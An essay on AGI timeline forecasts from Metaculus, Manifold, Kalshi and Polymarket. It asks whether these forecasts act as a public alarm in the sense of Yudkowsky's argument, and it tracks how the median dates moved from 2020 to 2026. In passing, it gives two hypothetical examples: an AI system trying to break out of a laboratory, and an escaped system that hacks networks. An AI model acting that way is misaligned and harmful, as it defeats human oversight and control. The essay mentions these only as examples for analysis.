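# Forecasting-platform AGI timelines as a public alarm indicator

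## What would make a forecast a public alarm?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. People who study AI disagree about when it will arrive and which test would show that it had. Since 2020, a few websites have collected estimates from many volunteers and published a combined, regularly updated date that anyone can look up for free. Metaculus is the best known. In 2022 and 2023, its date for AGI moved many years closer, and some readers wondered whether this was an alarm, meaning a public signal that would let governments, companies and researchers begin to act together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, had argued in 2017 that no such signal would ever come.

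### How a platform arrives at a date

A forecasting platform collects probability forecasts from many people, publishes an aggregate, and scores the forecasts once the outcome is clear. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started one such platform, Metaculus. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies such as AI. Every Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when and how it ends. The Metaculus *FAQ* contrasts forecasting with opinion polls, which ask how people feel and often have no right answer. Forecasters predict something that can be checked, and they build up a track record.

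A prediction market produces a forecast through trading. People buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so if a contract that would pay $1 sells for 30 cents, one can read the price as a probability of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the real chance is higher has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. Metaculus users state their probabilities directly instead of trading. Manifold is a prediction market, though it uses play money, and its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies a Metaculus question of the same name, including the resolution criteria. Those criteria avoid the vagueness of "AGI" by listing feats that a single system must manage, among them a two-hour conversation with human judges who may send it images and audio as well as text.

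On a question about a date, each Metaculus user draws a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site combines these curves into one, the Community Prediction. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones. Forecast number n, counting from the oldest (1) to the newest (N), gets a weight proportional to e^√n. As a result, about √N people have to forecast or update before the Community Prediction changes much.

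On a question with 1,800 forecasters whose forecasts all still stand, the newest 57 or so, about 3%, carry half of the total weight. This weighting helps anyone who wants to use the date as a warning, because the aggregate can respond to news within days. But it also lets a few dozen people shift the date, and an outsider cannot tell from the date alone whether a thousand forecasters changed their minds or fifty did.

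Metaculus leaves bots out of the aggregate by default. It also withdraws stale forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. That limit makes sense for a question that runs for six months, but Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. A forecast on that question can therefore stay in the aggregate for almost eighteen years, although newer forecasts carry more weight.

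*Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus Community Prediction* (Bosse, 2023) recomputed the aggregate on yes/no questions with each user left out in turn. More than 90% of individual contributions changed the accuracy score by no more than 2%. A few had much larger effects, and even on questions with over a hundred forecasters, one person could improve or worsen the score by 5 to 10%. Bosse, who disclosed that he worked for Metaculus, called the recency-weighted median "a bit jumpy at times" but hard to beat. Yes/no questions are simpler than probability curves over dates, so his figures apply only loosely to AGI timelines, but they are a reason not to read much into a small change in a forecast.

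The published date is a median, which people often misread. It is the date by which the aggregate forecast gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. In late October 2025, the page of a related question by a user listed as Anthony (2020) showed the general-AI question with a median of June 2033 and quartile dates of 13 October 2028 and June 2045. The aggregate therefore gave a 25% chance that a developer would announce a qualifying system within three years, a 50% chance that one would by mid-2033, and a 25% chance that nobody would have done so by June 2045. The middle half of the probability covers more than sixteen years, so "Forecasters expect AGI in 2033" is a poor summary. Somebody who has to prepare for an early arrival should probably care more about 2028.

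The median can also hide movement in the rest of the forecast. Another snapshot of the question, with 1,741 forecasters, had a median of July 2032 and quartile dates of 28 November 2027 and December 2041, with 1.4% of the probability beyond 2199. The two snapshots' medians are eleven months apart, but their upper quartile dates are three and a half years apart. Two platforms could also publish different years even if their forecasters held exactly the same opinion. One snapshot of the copy on Manifold gave an "expected" year of about 2036, but that figure is an average, and a long tail of late dates raises an average more than a median.

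### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary fire alarm is rather weak evidence of a fire. He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding an actual fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much stronger evidence, yet people hesitate when they see smoke and leave when the alarm rings. His explanation was that the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. People can then leave without looking foolish.

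He relied on an experiment from Latané and Darley (1968), *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, in which students filled in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors who had been told to feign apathy. When three real students sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups (38%). The other five groups did nothing, even when the smoke grew thick enough to make them cough.

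The 38% figure counts groups and the 75% figure counts individuals, so comparing them directly understates the effect of being in a group. If each of three students had independently behaved as the lone students did, the chance that at least one would speak up would be 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 38% and 98% is too large for chance to explain.

It is harder to say why company had this effect. Yudkowsky attributes it to pluralistic ignorance, in which each student is worried but tries to look calm so as not to seem panicky, and sees others who look calm for the same reason. This could stop a student from acting in two ways. The student may believe that there is a fire and be too embarrassed to move, or may take the others' calm as evidence and conclude that there is no fire. We can't tell these apart from the three percentages alone, and the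 difference matters a lot for a forecast. If people have dropped a correct belief because their neighbours seem calm, a credible published probability might restore it. If they are embarrassed, a better number won't help as long as they are unsure who else takes it seriously.

Yudkowsky came down firmly for embarrassment. If people hesitated because they thought fire improbable, he argued, they would hesitate even more at a bell, which is the weaker sign, and they do not. It is a neat argument, though it leaves out something. Schools and offices drill people to leave when the bell rings, and nobody drills them to leave at the sight of smoke, so habit could account for part of the difference. (The researcher Katja Grace has disputed his account of real alarms more broadly.)

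He then turned to AI, where many people in 2017 thought AGI was too far off for safety work to be useful yet. He thought they were implicitly planning to wait for a later event that would signal to everybody that it was time to start, and he gave several reasons to expect no such event.

Experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming even when they are about to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone outside the leading project is likely to be even more surprised. Researchers also judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard their work feels with current tools, and work at the frontier always feels hard.

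Milestones also fail as alarms because a sceptic can always reply, often correctly, that the feat did not require much intelligence. The first impressive feats machines achieve tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers mostly learned that chess is easier than it looks, though some people had once thought that winning would take something close to general intelligence. Yudkowsky raised his own estimate of AI progress after a program mastered Go, but he saw no way to make everyone else do so and thought the evidence would always be arguable.

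He also criticized forecasts, citing a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. A random subset, asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. He took the gap as a sign that respondents had no real model behind their numbers. The questionnaire may explain part of the gap, since the first group had already estimated dates for several particular occupations, which could have pushed their final answer later. Either way, a median date can move by decades when the wording changes, which is a serious problem for using one as a public alarm.

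He therefore predicted that nothing short of a running AGI would serve as a fire alarm. He added that institutions that had ignored a distant danger would not suddenly become competent when they saw a nearer one. He allowed that it might become respectable to say AGI was fifteen or even ten years away, but he expected the disagreement to continue. A short median timeline on a forecasting website is therefore compatible with his view. To refute him, one would have to show that people both knew that others accepted the date and felt free to act on it.

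Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky presents a thought experiment that fits forecasting platforms almost exactly, although he was not writing about them. Suppose you believe that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within N years. Then suppose that everyone else on Earth believes this too, and that everyone agrees it is right to carry out some policy P when the chance is 50% within N years. If the second situation makes you feel much more ready to act, he argued, then your hesitation was not about N. A median date provides only N, without the shared belief or the agreement on P.

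### Evidence, alarm and trigger

The thought experiment suggests that a published forecast might serve three purposes. It might be evidence that changes what a reader believes about when AGI will arrive. It might be an alarm that people know others have also seen, so that acting on it is no longer embarrassing. Or it might be a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that commits named parties to a named action once it is met.

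If the thermometer in a shared office refrigerator reads 12°C one morning, anyone who looks has excellent evidence that the milk and somebody's leftover chicken are going off. But whoever looks doesn't know who else has looked, supposes that someone has probably called for a repair, and would feel awkward throwing out a colleague's lunch. No rule gives anyone the job, so the chicken stays there. Emailing the reading to the whole office would turn the thermometer into an alarm, because everybody would then know that everybody had heard, and throwing out the chicken would no longer seem strange. A rule that the caretaker empties the refrigerator whenever it reads above 8°C at nine o'clock would turn the thermometer into a trigger, which would work even if nobody else ever learned of the reading.

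An office building's fire bell is the reverse case. It is poor evidence of fire but a very good alarm, and it is usually also a trigger, since the building's rules require people to leave when it sounds. In his comparison, Yudkowsky attributes the whole effect to common knowledge, but some of it may come from the rule.

On its own, the Metaculus date is like the thermometer. It is public in the sense that anyone can open the page, but readers can't tell from it whether a minister or the head of an AI company has seen it too, and no one has committed to act when the date reaches a given year. A more accurate forecast would be better evidence, but it would not solve either problem.

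### The quarrel over the word in March 2023

That month a user of the forum LessWrong posted *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, noted that Yudkowsky had ruled out a fire alarm, and asked, "perhaps this is the fire alarm?" One reader answered that it obviously was not, since most governments did not know that Metaculus existed or what a prediction market was. Another questioned why governments mattered, since an alarm keeps buzzing even if everyone in the room is deaf, and it doesn't guarantee any particular response. A third objected that the point of the comparison on LessWrong was the effect on people's behaviour, and a fourth said that people in offices often ignore fire alarms.

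The meaning of "fire alarm" had shifted by then, which explains some of the misunderstanding. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* defines the term as an event signalling that AGI may be imminent, and notes that later writers sometimes leave out the social psychology that was central to Yudkowsky's use of it. It also distinguishes a fire alarm, which concerns capability and need not involve any harm, from a "warning shot", in which an AI system misbehaves or does damage, for instance by trying to break out of a laboratory.

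The reader who insisted on behaviour interpreted Yudkowsky correctly. A signal that nobody hears creates no common knowledge, and on the looser usage almost any striking forecast would count as an alarm. But if the definition by effect is taken literally, a signal is an alarm only when people act. Nobody could then ever say that an alarm sounded and people failed to respond, which plainly happens in offices.

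Yudkowsky spoke of what an alarm makes acceptable, so an alarm can work even when people don't act on it. An employee may stay at her desk to finish an email while the bell rings, but the bell has worked if she could have walked out without anyone thinking her odd. A forecast would pass the same test if an official or a laboratory director could cite the date as grounds for a step that requires sacrifice, and expect colleagues to recognise the date and take it seriously.

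The reader who brought up governments had a point by that test. He suggested that governments might pay more attention to a YouGov poll in which 46% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Such a poll provides almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive, but worried people can learn from it how many others are worried, which they can't learn from a median date.

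## What were the platforms asked, and how did their AGI dates move?

Metaculus runs two questions about AGI, and people often quote the date from the one with the easier test as if it were the forecast for AGI in general. In April 2022 their median dates were thirteen years apart, so readers need to know which test a quoted date refers to.

### The weak-AGI question

Anthony, the user who wrote the easier question, opened it on 18 January 2020. Its first title had no "weakly" in it. In the original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, he noted that AGI is hard to define precisely, and said he wanted a definition that connects with established benchmarks, even if that set a somewhat lower bar. A single system has to do four things, all of which a typical college-educated person could easily do:

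- Pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with a program and try to tell it from a person, of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner competition for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The piano didn't fit through the door because it was too wide", the word "it" means the piano, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", it means the door.
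- Match the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The system must work from images of the exam pages and may have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

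The system also has to be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects it sees while playing. Anthony added this rule to keep out bundles of specialised programs.

The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers confidently and credibly state that they have one. In a dispute, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice vote. The resolution date is the day the system and its abilities first became public, even if the judges decide later. A ruling in 2028 could therefore set a resolution date in 2026.

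### The general-AI question

The harder question opened seven months later, in August 2020. Here the standard is what "at least some humans" can do, and Metaculus again lists four feats for one unified system:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, with judges who have instructions to ask difficult questions and unmask the machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
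- Score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a test of knowledge compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The test, usually called MMLU, covers dozens of academic fields.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

One successful demonstration is enough for the conversation and for the model car. The resolution rules are slightly looser than for the weak-AGI question, because a committee of the question's author and two experts can declare it settled without waiting for a dispute.

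### What the tests leave out

Neither list includes harm, jobs or money. In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, Leong (2022) pointed out that the weak-AGI date had suddenly moved earlier. Ryan Carey warned in a comment that the four tasks were "already almost solved" and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. Leong agreed that the criteria were not quite what people usually mean by AGI, but thought a system that met them would surely have immense implications.

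The general-AI question is harder to satisfy, but it could still resolve too early or too late. Forecasting AI Futures' *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of AGI questions from early 2025, pointed out that a system might meet all four criteria and still not work independently enough to replace remote workers. An AI that could do every intellectual task might also arrive before any robot could build the car. Even if a company lost control of a system that could break into computer networks better than any human, the question would stay open if that system hadn't built the car.

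Some forecasters doubt that the harder test is hard enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* resolves on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the system that passes the test AGI. One copy showed a 76% chance that the creator would not, but it had only seven traders, so the figure is weak evidence.

Metaculus also asks about the consequences of AGI, in separate questions with far fewer forecasters. In a mid-2026 listing, about 1,900 people had forecast on the general-AI question. Only 28 had forecast the share of Americans in work five years after AGI (median 39.7%, against roughly 60% in recent years), and 35 had forecast world economic growth at that point (7.4% a year). The question of whether humans would be extinct five years after AGI had 168 forecasters, whose aggregate probability was 1%. An official deciding how urgently to act would presumably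 want these answers at least as much as the date.

### How one item can hold a question open

Each question requires the same system to achieve all four feats, so its date depends on the slowest. Suppose a forecaster gives each feat an 80% chance of being achieved by 2030. The chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%, if the feats were independent, but better AI helps with all of them, so the right figure is somewhere between 41% and 80%. The forecaster could therefore think each feat likely by 2030 and still reasonably give a later median for all four together.

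The item holding up the weak-AGI question is probably *Montezuma's Revenge*, which need not be the most difficult one on the list. A score of 600 in school mathematics cannot be what keeps the question open in 2026. But a laboratory gains little from training its main language model to play a 1980s video game within a 100-hour limit, or from announcing that the model could do it. The rules require a verdict on a whole system and don't provide for checking off items one at a time, so there is no official tally of what remains.

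A model trained on a large part of the internet has very likely seen more than ten SAT exams, and a strict judge could disqualify it for that, no matter how good it is at mathematics. Forecasters therefore have to predict what AI will be able to do, what someone will choose to demonstrate, and how three judges will interpret the rules.

The general-AI question has a similar problem. In early 2025, *Forecasting AGI* put the best known MMLU average at 88.7%, just short of the required 90%, and noted that developers had not tested most of the leading models on either MMLU or APPS. The only APPS score it could cite was GPT-4's 22%, though it estimated that OpenAI's newer o3 would exceed 50%. Laboratories tend to move on to harder benchmarks, so a required score can go unreported even when a model could reach it. And if more than a tenth of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a system that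 answers every question correctly will score below 90%. The survey suggested that robotics would probably be the last requirement met, unless APPS contained too many such errors.

### The weak-AGI date from 2020 to 2026

The weak-AGI median was 2050 in early 2020, when about twenty people had answered, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (news article, spring 2023). A reader of Leong's post observed that it had dropped to 2032 by August 2020 and climbed back to 2047 by October 2021. The median had thus moved at least fifteen years in each direction before the fall that attracted so much attention.

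That fall began in April 2022. On 12 April, Leong reported a median of 2036, six years earlier than before, and described it as the date of "the first AGI". Carey's remark about four nearly solved tasks shows that this was the weak-AGI question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a forecasting column, named the question correctly. It reported that the date had stayed around the 2040s for about a year and then fallen to 2033 within a week, the sharpest correction in the question's history. It also noted that the date had been at 2033 once before, in 2020.

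A blog post, New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), records a median of November 2032 at about two in the afternoon on 19 April, and of 14 June 2032 less than three hours later. Two months after that, the median was January 2029. By early July it had become about ten weeks later, and on 9 December, nine days after the release of ChatGPT, it was 30 October 2027. The blogger wondered whether ChatGPT had moved the date and concluded that if so, it was "not by much". That seems right, because *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) gives a median of 2028 at the end of October.

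The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was at its earliest in spring 2023, when The Decoder reported it as January 2026. That month has passed, and the question is still open. A later copy of the question page, from 2024 at the latest, showed a median of October 2027.

An archived copy may have been saved well after the forecast it shows, so some dates in the table below are only the latest that the forecast could have been made. The total number of forecasters grows over time, which helps put the copies in order.

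| Date of forecast | Forecasters | Weak-AGI median | Quartile dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 20 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | | 2032 | | Leong |
| October 2021 | | 2047 | | Leong |
| Around March 2022 | | October 2042 | | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 354 | 2036 | | Leong |
| 21 April 2022 | | 30 January 2032 | | New Savanna |
| 19 June 2022 | | 9 January 2029 | | New Savanna |
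| 31 October 2022 | | 2028 | | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | | 30 October 2027 | | New Savanna |
| Spring 2023 | 747 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| By late 2024 | 1,523 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025, March 2032 | Metaculus |
| By July 2025 | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025, May 2030 | Metaculus |
| By August 2025 | 1,674 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026, June 2030 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | about 1,700 | 17 October 2027 | | Anthony |
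| By June 2026 | about 1,700 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026, March 2032 | Metaculus |
| By 26 July 2026 | about 1,800 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026, November 2029 | Metaculus |

The median AGI dates forecast in December 2022 and July 2026 are eight weeks apart. In between, the median moved earlier by almost two years, then later by almost two and a half, before returning close to where it started.

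Forecasters did not foresee the 2022 drop in AGI dates, even when asked about it directly. In July 2020 Metaculus opened a side question, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), about the AGI date that the site's best forecasters would give two years later. The general-AI question did not exist yet, so this must have referred to the weak-AGI one. The 81 participants had a median of May 2035 and a lower quartile of May 2031. The answer turned out to be June 2030. The side question closed on 26 April 2022, so participants still had a couple of weeks to react to that month's news.

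### The general-AI date from 2022 to 2026

The median date for the harder question moved even further, from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year, according to The Decoder. On 20 April 2022 it was 2045, with quartiles of 2032 and 2067, according to a reader's reply to *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (Gaensbauer, 2022). If The Decoder's mid-2057 figure is from a few weeks before that, the median fell by about twelve years in the same weeks that the weak-AGI date fell. It reached 2040 by the end of October.

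Hadshar's figures for that day can be compared with forecasts from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on catastrophic risks, which had 169 participants. One question was when an AI would be able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve APPS problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar judged this harder than Metaculus' weak-AGI test and easier than its general-AI test, so the Metaculus crowd would presumably have given a date between 2028 and 2040. The median date was 2060 among the tournament's superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-range questions, and 2046 among its experts. Only about 33 superforecasters and two dozen experts answered, but the choice of forecasters evidently mattered about as much as the choice of test.

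By March 2023 the general-AI date was about ten years away. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one reader fitted a straight line to the forecasts and found that the predicted year was falling by 5.5 years for every year that passed. On that trend, the predicted date would match the current date in October 2025. Using only forecasts from 2022 onwards, the rate was 16 years per year and the dates would match on 31 October 2023. Another reader saw an inverted V, with the date rising throughout 2021 and then dropping sharply. A third replied that the forecasts could equally well show a single steep fall in early 2022 followed by a plateau.

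The plateau fits what happened later much better than the line does. The line was supposed to reach the present in October 2025, but the median that month was June 2033.

| Date of forecast | Forecasters | General-AI median | Quartile dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around March 2022 | | mid-2057 | | The Decoder |
| 20 April 2022 | | 2045 | 2032, 2067 | Gaensbauer |
| 31 October 2022 | | 2040 | | Hadshar |
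| Spring 2023 | | October 2031 | | The Decoder |
| 2023 or 2024 | 1,421 | 29 November 2031 | June 2027, April 2042 | Metaculus |
| By late 2024 | | 31 July 2032 | | Metaculus |
| By February 2025 | 1,499 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026, April 2038 | Metaculus |
| Early 2025 | | mid-2030 | December 2026, March 2039 | Forecasting AI Futures |
| By August 2025 | 1,741 | July 2032 | November 2027, December 2041 | Metaculus |
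| 30 October 2025 | about 1,800 | June 2033 | October 2028, June 2045 | Anthony |
| By June 2026 | about 1,900 | February 2033 | March 2029, June 2041 | Metaculus |
| By 26 July 2026 | about 1,900 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028, October 2036 | Metaculus |

(The copies from "2023 or 2024" and "by late 2024" could belong in either order.)

Metaculus users' general-AI date moved more than three years later during 2025, and other forecasters also moved their dates later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor*, which tracks forecasters who have published at least two precise dates, found that only Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date in 2025. Everyone on its list who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

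Metaculus was slower to move to earlier dates. Its median was September 2032 on 15 March 2026, according to a page stored by Longterm Wiki, and February 2033 in a copy made no later than June. The most recent listing gives 8 November 2030, more than two years earlier. That forecast must date from between 15 May and 26 July, because the listing shows a question about Italian gas storage on 15 May as settled and a search index already held it on 26 July. The upper quartile date moved most, from June 2041 to October 2036. The middle half of the probability now covers about eight and a half years, compared with 35 years in April 2022 and almost 17 in October 2025. Forecasters now put less probability on late dates, but the lower quartile date is still a year and a half later than it was in early 2025.

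Since spring 2023, the general-AI median has moved only eleven months earlier, but three years have also passed, so the remaining wait has halved, from about eight and a half years to a little over four. People watching for sudden changes in the date would have noticed little apart from some movement back and forth. But the shorter wait matters a great deal to someone who needs, say, five years to set up a regulator, because they could no longer finish before the median date.

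The two AGI dates also fit poorly with a third Metaculus forecast, of the time between weak AGI and superintelligence. A superintelligent system should be able to pass the general-AI test, so this interval should be at least as long as the gap between the two AGI dates. In March 2023 the gap was almost eight years but the interval was 42.6 months, and a reader of the LessWrong post complained about the inconsistency. In the mid-2026 listing, the gap was 38 months and the interval 28. The mismatch is much smaller, but adding the interval to the weak-AGI date still puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the first general AI. The medians come from different groups of people and need not add up exactly, and the robotics item may account for some of the difference.

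### Contracts on Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction markets could provide a check on these dates, but most of their AGI contracts are about something else. Manifold's *AGI When*, which supplies the countdown clock on Manifold's AI page, has attracted about 1,100 traders. It resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, with no video game or model car task. It refers traders to a Metaculus question and to a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor for guidance on the test.

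The traders have spent much of their time on what would count. One pointed to an experiment in which participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Others replied that those conversations lasted five minutes, whereas the market calls for hours of questioning by skilled judges. Another trader, who had bet heavily on "after 2025", worried about losing everything if AGI came after 2050, since it was unclear whether the last option, 2049, included later years. (Others assured him that it did.)

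The market's headline number is hard to use. It is an average, like the one on Manifold's copy of the general-AI question. At one point it showed an "expected" year of 2031, while a trader who added up the prices found a 62% chance for 2025 to 2029, which implies a median no later than 2029. Another copy of the page shows 2046.

A second group of Manifold markets uses a definition closer to the ordinary meaning of AGI. A user called RemNi asked whether AGI would arrive before each of the coming years, and defined it as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. In early 2025, *Forecasting AGI* reported that the prices implied a 14% chance before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. This put the median in early 2028, more than two years before Metaculus' general-AI date at the time. The survey suggested that the criteria, particularly the robotics item, could explain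 the difference. That is plausible, but the two sites also have different users, and nobody has asked both groups the same question on a large scale. The closest match is Manifold's copy of the general-AI question, which has 23 traders.

*Forecasting AGI* described contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade with real money, that would pay out if OpenAI or one of its official representatives said during 2025 that the company had created AGI. Early that year, the prices implied a 24% chance on Kalshi and 27% on Polymarket. *Forecasting AGI* treated these figures as overstating the chance of AGI itself, because a company might make the announcement as marketing. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also gave it a reason to care about the word. As the survey described it, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, which the two companies had defined as a system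 able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

By 30 October 2025, the forecast on a similar Metaculus question, about whether any major laboratory would claim AGI that year, had dropped to 1%. Such forecasts are some evidence of what companies will announce, but very little evidence of when a dangerous or economically important system will exist.

Some later contracts have longer horizons. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reported in early 2026 that Kalshi traders gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and that Polymarket's odds of AGI by 2027 were 9%. The two figures are compatible because the deadlines are three years apart and the first covers only one company.

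None of these markets is old enough to show the fall in AGI dates during 2022 and 2023. The earliest year in *AGI When* was 2024, RemNi's series began with the chance of AGI before 2026, and the OpenAI contracts covered only 2025. Of the four platforms, only Metaculus has a record of the fall, so that record cannot be compared with market prices from the same period.

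## Did the 2022–2023 drop carry news or noise?

In about a year, the weak-AGI median fell from October 2042 to January 2026, and the general-AI median fell from 2045 or later to October 2031. Forecasters may have shortened their timelines because they learned something about AI in that time. But the medians may also have fallen because new people with shorter timelines joined, or because forecasters copied one another.

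### New results in AI

There was plenty of AI news in spring 2022. On 29 March, DeepMind described Chinchilla, a language model that beat much larger ones because its developers had trained it on more text, so companies could evidently get better models from the same computing budget. On 4 April, Google announced PaLM, a very large language model that did well on common-sense and reasoning problems. Two days later, OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The weak-AGI median was 2036 by 12 April and January 2032 by 21 April.

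DeepMind published Gato on 12 May, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was directly relevant to the rule that one unified system must do everything. The median forecast for weak AGI shifted to a date three years earlier between 21 April and 19 June.

The match is looser for the general-AI question. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one reader placed the turning point around December 2021 but could not think of anything pivotal from that month. Another thought the data too noisy to pick out a month, but suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, as a technique people had begun to notice around then. Researchers publish impressive AI work almost every month, so anyone looking for a cause near a turning point will find one, which makes a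 match in timing fairly weak evidence.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT barely moved the weak-AGI median, perhaps because many people who forecast AI had seen similar models before its release. Developers could already use such models, and ChatGPT gave the public an easy way to talk to one.

GPT-4 was a bigger step on the tests named in the questions. OpenAI reported a score of 700 on SAT mathematics, where the weak-AGI question requires about 600, and 86.4% on MMLU, where the general-AI question requires 90%. The general-AI median fell from 2040 at the end of October 2022 to October 2031 in spring 2023. The Decoder gave advances in language models as the probable reason, which is plausible but was a journalist's guess about what forecasters were thinking.

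### Seventy new forecasters

In an April 2022 comment on Leong's post, Basil Halperin asked whether existing forecasters had moved their dates or new ones had joined with earlier dates. The number of forecasters on the weak-AGI question had risen from 284 to 354 within a month, and another commenter counted about 60 new forecasters in the previous few days.

Seventy newcomers could noticeably shift the median even if nobody else changed their forecast. Suppose all 70 named dates well before the old median, while the other 284 forecasts stayed the same. A simple median, which counts everyone equally, would then be roughly the 177th earliest of 354 forecasts. Of the earliest 177, 70 would belong to newcomers and 107 would be old forecasts. Those 107 are about 38% of the 284 old forecasts, so the median would fall from the 50th percentile of the old forecasts to about the 38th.

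In April 2022 the general-AI question had a median of 2045 and a lower quartile of 2032, which puts its 38th percentile at about 2038. If the weak-AGI forecasts were spread about as widely, newcomers alone could have produced a drop of six or seven years, roughly the size of the one Leong reported.

Metaculus, though, gives recent forecasts extra weight in its median, so the newest 70 of 354 carry about 87% of the total weight, and the newest two dozen carry half. If the 70 newcomers were also the 70 most recent forecasters, the published date would have been close to their own median, whatever the other 284 predicted. A Metaculus employee noted in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* that a forecast's weight depends on how many newer forecasts there are, not its age. A forecast can therefore keep most of its weight for a year if few people forecast after it, or lose nearly all of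 it within a week if many do.

But the weighting treats a returning forecaster's revision the same as a newcomer's first forecast, giving both the most weight. Halperin's numbers show that an influx of new forecasters could have caused the whole drop, but not that it did. To find out, someone would have to separate the first-time entries from the revisions in the individual forecasts.

The side question on Metaculus about top forecasters partly tests whether newcomers caused the drop. On 1 July 2022, the top forecasters' date was June 2030. Two days later, the weak-AGI median for the whole crowd was 21 March 2029, only about fifteen months earlier. If newcomers had caused the entire drop, the top forecasters should still have been near 2040, where the crowd had been in March 2022. This assumes that they had started from roughly the same date as the crowd, but it is the best evidence that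 experienced forecasters had changed their minds too.

An influx of new forecasters isn't necessarily noise, either. Halperin thought both kinds of change were informative. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* also tested removing the forecasters with the lowest reputation scores from the aggregate on yes/no questions, which made it slightly less accurate. New users start with a low score, so that filter may have removed mostly newcomers. The more specific worry about April 2022 is that people who come to a question because they have just read an alarmed post about it are more likely to be alarmed than people who don't come.

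### Copying

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones. The weak-AGI question had been open for more than two years by April 2022, so everyone forecasting on it could see the community's predicted date. In a discussion of *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, one participant reported looking for herding among Metaculus users and finding little, although users do like to enter the current median.

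Copying the published median would have slowed the drop, because each copy adds weight to the existing date. But if many people took their view from the same few posts, that could have sped it up. One commenter under Leong's post suspected something like this, pointing to hype about the new papers, panic on LessWrong and the reach of Scott Alexander's blog. The commenter also noted that nobody had money at stake on the question, and that a forecast on it also signals which group one belongs to.

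Some of the movement looks like an effect of publicity. Alexander's column, Astral Codex Ten, reported the drop to 2033 on 18 April. A blogger who had read it responded the next day with *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) and began checking the forecast. The blogger's readings, later collected in *The end of the world is getting nearer*, show that the median fell by five months that afternoon and by another four by 5:30 the next morning. Over the following day it moved by only a week.

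A popular column about the question could easily explain a nine-month drop in one night, but it is hard to think of an AI result that would. Nine months is small compared with the roughly ten years the forecast had already fallen since March. A reader who learns about PaLM from a column and then shortens their timeline is also still responding to PaLM, even if late and second-hand. But seventy people who have read the same post don't provide seventy independent judgments, and the aggregate can't correct for this.

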